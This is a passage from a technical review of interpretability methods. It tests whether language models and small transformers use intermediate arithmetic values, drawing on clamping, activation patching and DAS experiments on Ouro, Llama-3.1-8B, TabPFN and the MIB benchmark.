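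The operation test did less well. It passed at the semicolon in all five networks, but also at every other position scored, including the filler tokens, where clamping showed no effect on the answer. The value s is present at the fillers, but the network doesn't appear to use it there. A separate decoder could read it in 90% to 100% of cases in four networks and about 64% in the fifth, well above its accuracy for random functions of x and z. One of 270 new synthetic sets also passed, and this was a real false positive. A pass is therefore evidence that a value is present, but only clamping can show that the model uses it.

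Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, independently found the same difference between a value being present in a network and being used by it. They trained ten-layer transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B. The natural method is to divide N by B^D, round down, and take the remainder on division by B. A linear probe at the token for D could recover the rounded quotient almost perfectly (R² = 0.96).

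They then replaced what the answer tokens read from that token with the same information from another prompt. If the prompts differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed, even though the quotient usually differed. If they differed only in D, the answer switched to the other prompt's answer in 99.8% of cases. The answer tokens therefore use D from that token but not the quotient. Much of the quotient was readable even in untrained networks, so its presence is little evidence of what the networks learned in training. Darade and Thorat did not work out what happens at the answer tokens, and the network could still carry out the division there.

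### A country that the model never names

The small transformers show that the clamp can work, but not that it works in a pretrained model. To test this, Merin asked Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country that contains a given city. The model has to identify the country but never writes it.

Clamping the country's subspace at the city's token to its value for a city in another country made the model answer with that other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs. Replacing all the activations at that token had the same effect in 85% of pairs, and clamping a random subspace never did. A decoder could also identify the country at the last token of the prompt in 92% to 100% of cases from layer 12 on, but clamping the subspace there had no effect.

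That second result is a limited test, because replacing all the activations there, through layer 20, also did almost nothing. A subspace swap could therefore succeed only by creating an unnatural state, as happens with the dormant directions that Makelov and colleagues described, and the clamp avoided this error. The success at the city's token was also fairly easy to achieve, because removing the copy of the city's name left 99% of the country's subspace intact. In arithmetic problems, the equivalent removal sometimes leaves less of the subspace.

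### A faint a + b in Ouro-1.4B

In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Ouro, a family of language models that apply the same stack of layers up to four times before producing a token. They describe the repetitions as reasoning in the activations instead of in written text. If so, Ouro might compute intermediate values that it never writes.

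Ouro's accuracy doesn't settle this. Merin tested it on 200 school maths problems answered without written steps, and it got 6.5% right after one loop, 20% after two and 23% after four. Most of the gain came with the second loop, which also improves Ouro's results on tests that involve no arithmetic.

The main experiments use word problems. For example, Maya has 30 stickers, a friend gives her 30 more, and she uses 13. How many are left? The answer, a + b − c, is 47, and Ouro does not write the intermediate total of 60. Merin looked for the last digit of that total, 0, at the point where Ouro has written the 4 and is about to write the 7.

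In two initial studies, a probe read a + b about 21 percentage points better than copies alone allow. The first nevertheless missed its threshold for beating rival combinations of the digits, and the second passed a lower one set afterwards. The third study compared problems in which someone gives Maya stickers with problems in which someone takes them:

| Problem type | Variance explained by a + b | Variance explained by a − b |
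|---|---|---|
| Plus | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Minus | 0.1% | 0.8% |

The needed value leads by 0.2 points on plus problems and 0.7 on minus problems, so I is 0.45 points. Its average share is 0.7%, so the ratio is about 0.64 (0.63 from unrounded figures), which passes the threshold of 0.30.

The tens digit partly reveals whether the last digits produced a carry or a borrow. With that information also removed, the ratio was 0.57, against a threshold of 0.25 recalculated for this task. But the lead on plus problems fell to 0.1 points, with an interval only just above zero, so the result passed narrowly and the signal was very small.

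No probe can exclude a second explanation, that Ouro may have formed the answer first and mixed it with a copy of c. On last digits, the answer plus c equals a + b. In the example, 7 + 3 and 0 + 0 both give 0. Merin therefore also applied the operation test at the end of the sentence that gives b, before Ouro has read c, and found no clear sign of a + b there. The test usually detected a running total in synthetic activations when it was about as strong as the later trace, so Ouro probably had no total of that strength at this point. Ouro seems to take b from b's own token later, since replacing that token's activations moved the answer in 91% of pairs.

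### What an effect of 4% can mean

To test whether Ouro uses the trace, Merin clamped the subspace for a + b at the ends of the first three loops. The last digit changed to the predicted digit in about 4% of 2,000 pairs, compared with 0.3% for a random subspace and 91% for the subspace for the answer.

The original rule labelled a + b as unused because clamping the subspace for a − b changed the answer even more often. The small transformers showed that this was a poor comparison, since in networks that certainly use s, clamping the subspace for the opposite sign often changed the answer about as much as clamping the subspace for s. Compared with the random subspace alone, the effect in Ouro is 3.9 percentage points, with an interval from 2.7 to 5.1. This is too large to count a + b as unused but too small to count it as used, so the result is inconclusive.

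The small transformers also helped rule out one reason for such a weak effect. In Ouro, a + b accounts for only about 0.8% to 1% of the remaining variance, so the study might have failed to find the right subspace. Merin tested this by adding noise to the activations used to find s in the small networks, until the share of s fell from 32–47% to 0.5%. The form of clamp used on Ouro still detected s in all five networks, and at Ouro's signal level it moved the answer in 44% to 98% of pairs.

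If Ouro depended on a + b at this point as heavily as the small networks depend on s, and stored it in a similar way, the clamp should have changed far more than 4% of answers. The small networks support that conclusion, but they don't show that Ouro makes no use of a + b. The added noise affected only the search for the subspace, so the networks still held s at full strength, and nobody tested a network that encodes the value faintly.

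At the semicolon, a small network hasn't yet read w, so it cannot have formed the answer. In Ouro, however, the answer is already readable after the first loop and could override a change to a + b. Ouro might also use a + b on only a few problems. Either possibility would make the average effect small.

A further result suggests that part of the 4% comes from the answer. The pairs behind that figure share c, so a different a + b also means a different answer, and a subspace that contained a little of the answer could produce some of the effect. In other pairs, c differed so that both problems had the same answer. If Ouro used a + b, clamping it in these pairs should have produced an answer that neither problem had. The effect there met the rule for an unused value, even when compared with the random subspace alone.

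### When removing copies also removes the sum

Merin ran the clamps on Ouro before adding the step that removes the copies, so the copies were still in place. That step can also remove the partial sum, as it does in the sum-first network for (x + y)·z. The network's units hold S + z and S − z, where S = x + y. A larger x raises both units equally, so averaging the activations for each value of x gives differences along (1, 1)/√2, the direction that carries S. Removing the "copy" of x therefore removes all of S, and the clamp would show no effect even though the network is designed to add.

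Remainders avoid the problem when the digits are evenly distributed. If b is equally likely to be any digit, a does not help predict the last digit of a + b, so the averages for a contain no information about it, though in small samples they can contain some by chance. In the task from Kudo and colleagues, b has to be a single digit, so it is correlated with the numbers that produce it.

The five small transformers show how much the clamp suffers:

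| Copies removed before the clamp | Share of s's directions left | Networks in which the clamp detects s | The same, with s at 0.5% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| z | 55–67% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| x and z | 26–44% | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

When the copies of both x and z were removed, one network met the rule for an unused value, although the clamp changed its answer in 97% of pairs when the copies were left in. A negative result is weak evidence if the procedure has removed most of what it is supposed to test.

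### Are sub-answers ready before the written steps?

This affected the study's second application, which concerned a claim about chains of thought, the steps a language model writes before its answer. Kudo and colleagues had trained probes at every token and layer of nine models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probes predicted b correctly at most 50.5% of the time before the chain began, but reached 100% within it. Kudo and colleagues concluded that models work out sub-answers while writing the chain.

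Merin obtained a higher figure before the chain, 64%, which could suggest that the model already has b. In a short format where the model writes only b and then a, clamping b's subspace at the end of b's equation changed the written b in 30% of pairs. Projecting out the copied digit reduced this to 2%, while clamping the copied digit alone changed b in 96%. Nearly all of the apparent effect of an early b therefore came from the copied digit. In this format, 75% to 85% of b's directions remained after the projection, but the remaining effect counts as unclear, so the test cannot determine whether the model holds b before the chain.

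In the first study, only 35% to 54% survived when the model answered without a chain. For the decisive test, Merin therefore replaced all the activations, rather than just subspaces of them, at the five tokens between b's equation and the token just before the answer, after every layer at once.

The pairs for this test have the same answer but different values of b and k. For example, one problem could have k = 2 and b = 3 + 1, and the other k = 1 and b = 3 + 2, so that both give 6. If the five tokens carry b forward, replacing their activations in the first problem with those from the second should make the model add the first problem's k to the second's b and give 7. This happened in 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs. Replacing the activations at the token of the digit that differed instead gave the predicted answer in 88% to 90%. The model seems to read the digits from their own tokens late in the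 computation, without carrying b forward as a separate value, which agrees with the conclusion of Kudo and colleagues.

Pairs with equal answers cannot show whether those tokens carry the finished answer. With pairs that share k but have different answers, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in 8% of cases, which is again inconclusive, though too high to dismiss. Most of that effect came from the equals sign just before the answer, which may hold the answer itself or some combination of the inputs and k.

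## Arithmetic in pretrained models and what carries over

Merin's clamp worked on transformers trained on the task used to test it, but gave an inconclusive result on Ouro-1.4B. Three other studies look at arithmetic in models that were not trained for one particular calculation. One examines how a language model counts months, one how a model for tabular data handles a product, and one whether language models carry digits when they add.

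### Counting months in Llama-3.1-8B

A model could answer "What month is six months after August?" in two ways. It could treat the months as points on a circle and move six places from August to February, which is addition modulo 12. Or it could number the months, add 6 and 8 to get 14, and convert 14 into February. Feucht and colleagues had reasons to expect the circular method, because small transformers trained on modular addition compute with periodic features, and Llama-3.1-8B represents months, weekdays and hours as circles.

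They used DAS to search for three variables at the last token of the prompt: the starting month, the offset and the final month. They ran separate searches for weekdays, hours and plain sums such as "6+8=". Just before the feed-forward block of layer 18, swapping the starting month or the offset alone gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that block, the IIA for the starting month was about 80 points lower, while the IIA for the final month reached 100%. The block therefore seems to combine the two inputs. Weekdays and hours gave similar results. The inputs were harder to separate in plain sums, where the IIA was about 60% at this point.

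These scores can't distinguish the two routes, because both have a starting month, an offset and a final month, and the number 14 is not among the variables. The 100% score for the final month is also easy to achieve, for the same reason as the trivial total's score in GPT-2 small.

To test which route Llama uses, Feucht and colleagues swapped activations between different kinds of prompt, using the subspaces that DAS had found for the answers. If Llama went straight to the final month, prompts whose numbers add up to 3 and 15 would have the same effect after the swap, since both lead to March. But when they moved the activations into a plain addition prompt, the two sums produced different numbers. The model output the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14, and it never output a month. In the other direction, activations from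 "6+8=" made a month prompt produce February. Swaps in this direction worked in at least 40% of cases for each kind of concept, and for months they worked about as often as Llama is right without any intervention.

Llama's mistakes also fit the two-step route. With offsets of up to 24 months, Llama is always right when the sum is at most 12, but only 55% of the time when the sum wraps around the year. When it answered a month prompt wrongly, moving the activations from that prompt into a plain addition prompt still produced the correct total in 63% of interventions, so Llama often adds correctly and then fails to convert the result. Discarding wrong answers before the experiment would have hidden this.

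So the model did not use the mechanism the task suggested. Probes detected the circular representation of the months at the month's own token in every layer, but at the last token only reliably in layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

Llama adds with periodic features, as the small transformers do, but uses a different algorithm. Its features have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than calendars. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, and the features with periods 5 and 20 encode its remainders on division by 5 and 20, both of which are 2. Feucht and colleagues traced the sums to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the block. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the block to zero left it at 86%.

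### A product in TabPFN

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied TabPFN-2.5, a version of the table-prediction model discussed earlier, on data generated by y = a·b + c. They ran the model on clean data and on a corrupted version with shifted inputs. They then copied activations from the clean run into the corrupted one and measured how much of the clean prediction returned:

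recovery = (ŷ(patched) − ŷ(corrupted)) / (ŷ(clean) − ŷ(corrupted)).

Replacing a whole layer recovered about 100% of the prediction at each of the 18 layers. This follows from the way the model is built. Each layer receives only the output of the layer before it, so once that output matches the clean run, everything afterwards matches too. An untrained model would also recover fully at every layer, as long as its clean and corrupted predictions differed. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues consider the result consistent with a highly distributed representation, but it gives no information about where, or even whether, TabPFN multiplies a by b.

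Recovery is also the wrong measure for finding a product. Suppose the model predicts perfectly, giving 10 for the clean input (2, 3, 4) and 17 for the corrupted input (3, 4, 5). Swapping in only the clean value of a·b would give 6 + 5 = 11, a recovery of 86%. A site that held only the product would therefore score lower than a site that held everything.

Patching single attention heads was more informative because the design doesn't fix the result in advance. Each layer has three heads that combine information across the columns of the table. Restoring the clean activations of one head at a time had similar peak effects for all three, between 0.196 and 0.228 standard deviations. The peak effect of removing head 2 was 0.076 standard deviations, roughly five times that of removing either other head. This peak was in layer 0, but restoring head 2 had its largest effect in layer 6.

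On a second dataset, where the target is the square of the sum of 50 inputs, removing head 2 again had the largest effect, this time peaking at 0.074 standard deviations in layer 16. Patching heads 1 and 2 at their most influential layers moved the prediction away from the clean one.

These experiments show that some heads matter more than others, but not which head multiplies. To test that, one would take only a·b from the clean run and check whether the model predicts 11. Passing this test with a linear swap would be good evidence, as it was for x·z in the hand-built networks.

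### Carrying the one in a public benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, *MIB*, compares methods on the same tasks and models. Its arithmetic task for locating variables is two-digit addition, with the carry as the intermediate variable. For example, the base input 17 + 25 has a carry of 1, and the source input 30 + 47 has a carry of 0. Replacing only the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

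The methods differ in what they swap. DAS learns new directions to swap, while three others learn which members of a fixed set to swap: the model's own units, its principal components, or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The table gives each method's average IIA over layers as a percentage, with the best layer in brackets. The last column is for a multiple-choice task, where the variable is the position of the correct answer.

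| Method | Carry, Gemma-2-2B | Carry, Llama-3.1-8B | Answer position, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) | 77 (91) |
| Plain units | 33 (43) | 47 (58) | 66 (73) |
| Principal components | 32 (44) | 37 (56) | 53 (74) |
| Autoencoder features | 32 (44) | 38 (55) | 58 (65) |
| Whole vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) | 46 (68) |

Across the benchmark, DAS usually came first and plain units were a strong second. Autoencoder features generally did no better than plain units. DAS has an advantage because it is the only one of these methods that uses the algorithm to build its features. The ranking does not hold for the carry in Gemma, where the benchmark's developers consider every method to be at chance.

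The paper reports only faint signs of success in Llama, and the score expected from an inert site supports that caution. Half of the test pairs are random, and the other half seem designed to change the carry. (The paper describes these as pairs that leave the carry unchanged, but its example, 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, changes it.) An inert site would be right on about half of the random pairs and none of the others, so it would score about 25%.

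A site that holds the finished answer would do better. In the printed example, changing the carry turns 92 into 82, which is also the source's answer. If the other designed pairs work the same way, such a site would pass all of them and almost none of the random pairs, and so score about 50%. The best score for DAS in Llama is 65%. Full DAS scored 98% on the carries in Chang and colleagues' recurrent network, where an inert site gets 50%.

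The developers suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or may encode it nonlinearly. The work on months, which studied the same Llama model, makes the first explanation more plausible. A network that tracks a sum by its remainders on division by 10 and 100 can get 42 from 17 + 25 without computing whether 7 + 5 exceeds 9. Neither study tested this connection.

Later work has not made the carry much clearer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. One team submitted a version of DAS that adds a nonlinear step during training. It raised Llama's average for a city's country from 58% to 70%, but on the carry both it and ordinary DAS reached 65% at the best layer. The team's more flexible method has no reported result for the carry. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods may learn the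 variable themselves, and call for more controls.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes an unsupervised method that beats autoencoders by up to 15 points on the multiple-choice task and DAS at finding a city's continent, but its evaluation leaves out arithmetic. Muratore and Mathis add a useful baseline to the benchmark, a random subspace the same size as the one DAS uses. *Parasite Features* (2026) gives a more direct reason for doubt, reporting spurious features in both the carry task and a nonsensical grammar task built from unrelated features.

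### Where small networks mislead

A small network may store the partial sum at one site, so swapping the activation there changes the answer completely. Llama adds using features with several periods at once. When Feucht and colleagues set the two neurons that track odd and even sums to zero, some probability shifted from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, but the rest of the mechanism remained. To steer the answer with the periodic features, they had to enlarge them tenfold, which suggests that these features alone may not override later computation. A weak effect in a large model could therefore mean that a site does nothing, or that it is one of many sites sharing the same job.

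Large models also keep their inputs readable. The sum-first network merges x and y, so no swap for x·z can be reliable at that layer. Such swaps can't be ruled out in the same way in Llama, because probes can read the starting month at its own token in every layer. An experimenter who finds a sum at any layer therefore has to consider whether the method built it from stored inputs.

Choosing which algorithms to test is another problem. For x + y + z, seven plausible values cover the candidates. For arithmetic on calendar months, the obvious candidate was wrong, and researchers found a better one by testing whether activations from one task worked in another. The school method of carrying digits may also be wrong for two-digit addition. A low IIA for the carry rules out that method at the sites searched, but it doesn't show what the model does instead.

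A computer can test a small arithmetic network on all million pairs of digit inputs, but no set of prompts covers everything a language model might read. Feucht and colleagues studied additions to a starting time and left out questions such as "What month is four months before July?", but they found that the 28 neurons matter for prompt templates they had not used before. In TabPFN, changing the function moved the peak effect of head 2 from layer 0 to layer 16, so a location found on a·b + c may not hold for another formula.

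### Failures that carry over

A method's failure on a small network is arguably informative even when its success is not. The product-first network is a counterexample to the usual interpretation of passing a test for x + y. The same logic applies to larger models, which could even contain the product-first network as a part. Similarly, a three-unit network that copies its inputs is enough to show why whole-layer patching in TabPFN must succeed. However, counterexamples cannot show how often a method fails.

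The benchmark allows a rough check on this asymmetry because it tests circuit-finding methods on both an InterpBench network and pretrained models. For the InterpBench network, the score is the chance that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. For the pretrained models, the score measures how much the proposed circuits differ from the full model in how strongly they favor the right answer, so lower is better. In the names task, the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name.

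| Method | InterpBench (higher is better) | Names, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | Names, Llama-3.1-8B (lower is better) | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| EAP-ig | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| Patching estimates for whole components | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
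| Exact patching of connections | 0.28 | 0.02 | not run | not run |

Information flow routes, a method that compares vectors for similarity without intervening, did as well as EAP-ig on the InterpBench network but worse than a random choice on the names task in Llama. The method that estimates effects for whole components did poorly on InterpBench and remained far behind EAP-ig on the pretrained models, as expected from the argument.

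Exact patching is the exception. It did worse than random on the InterpBench network but had the best score on the names task in GPT-2 small. The benchmark's developers used fewer examples for this method because it is slow, and they suggest that this may explain its uneven results. On Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.49 for names and 0.36 for multiple choice, much worse than EAP-ig. When a method scores poorly on a small network, it is therefore worth finding out why before rejecting it. A flaw in the test itself, as with x + y in the product-first network, will also affect large models, but a shortage of examples or the unusually small gradients of the InterpBench networks may not.
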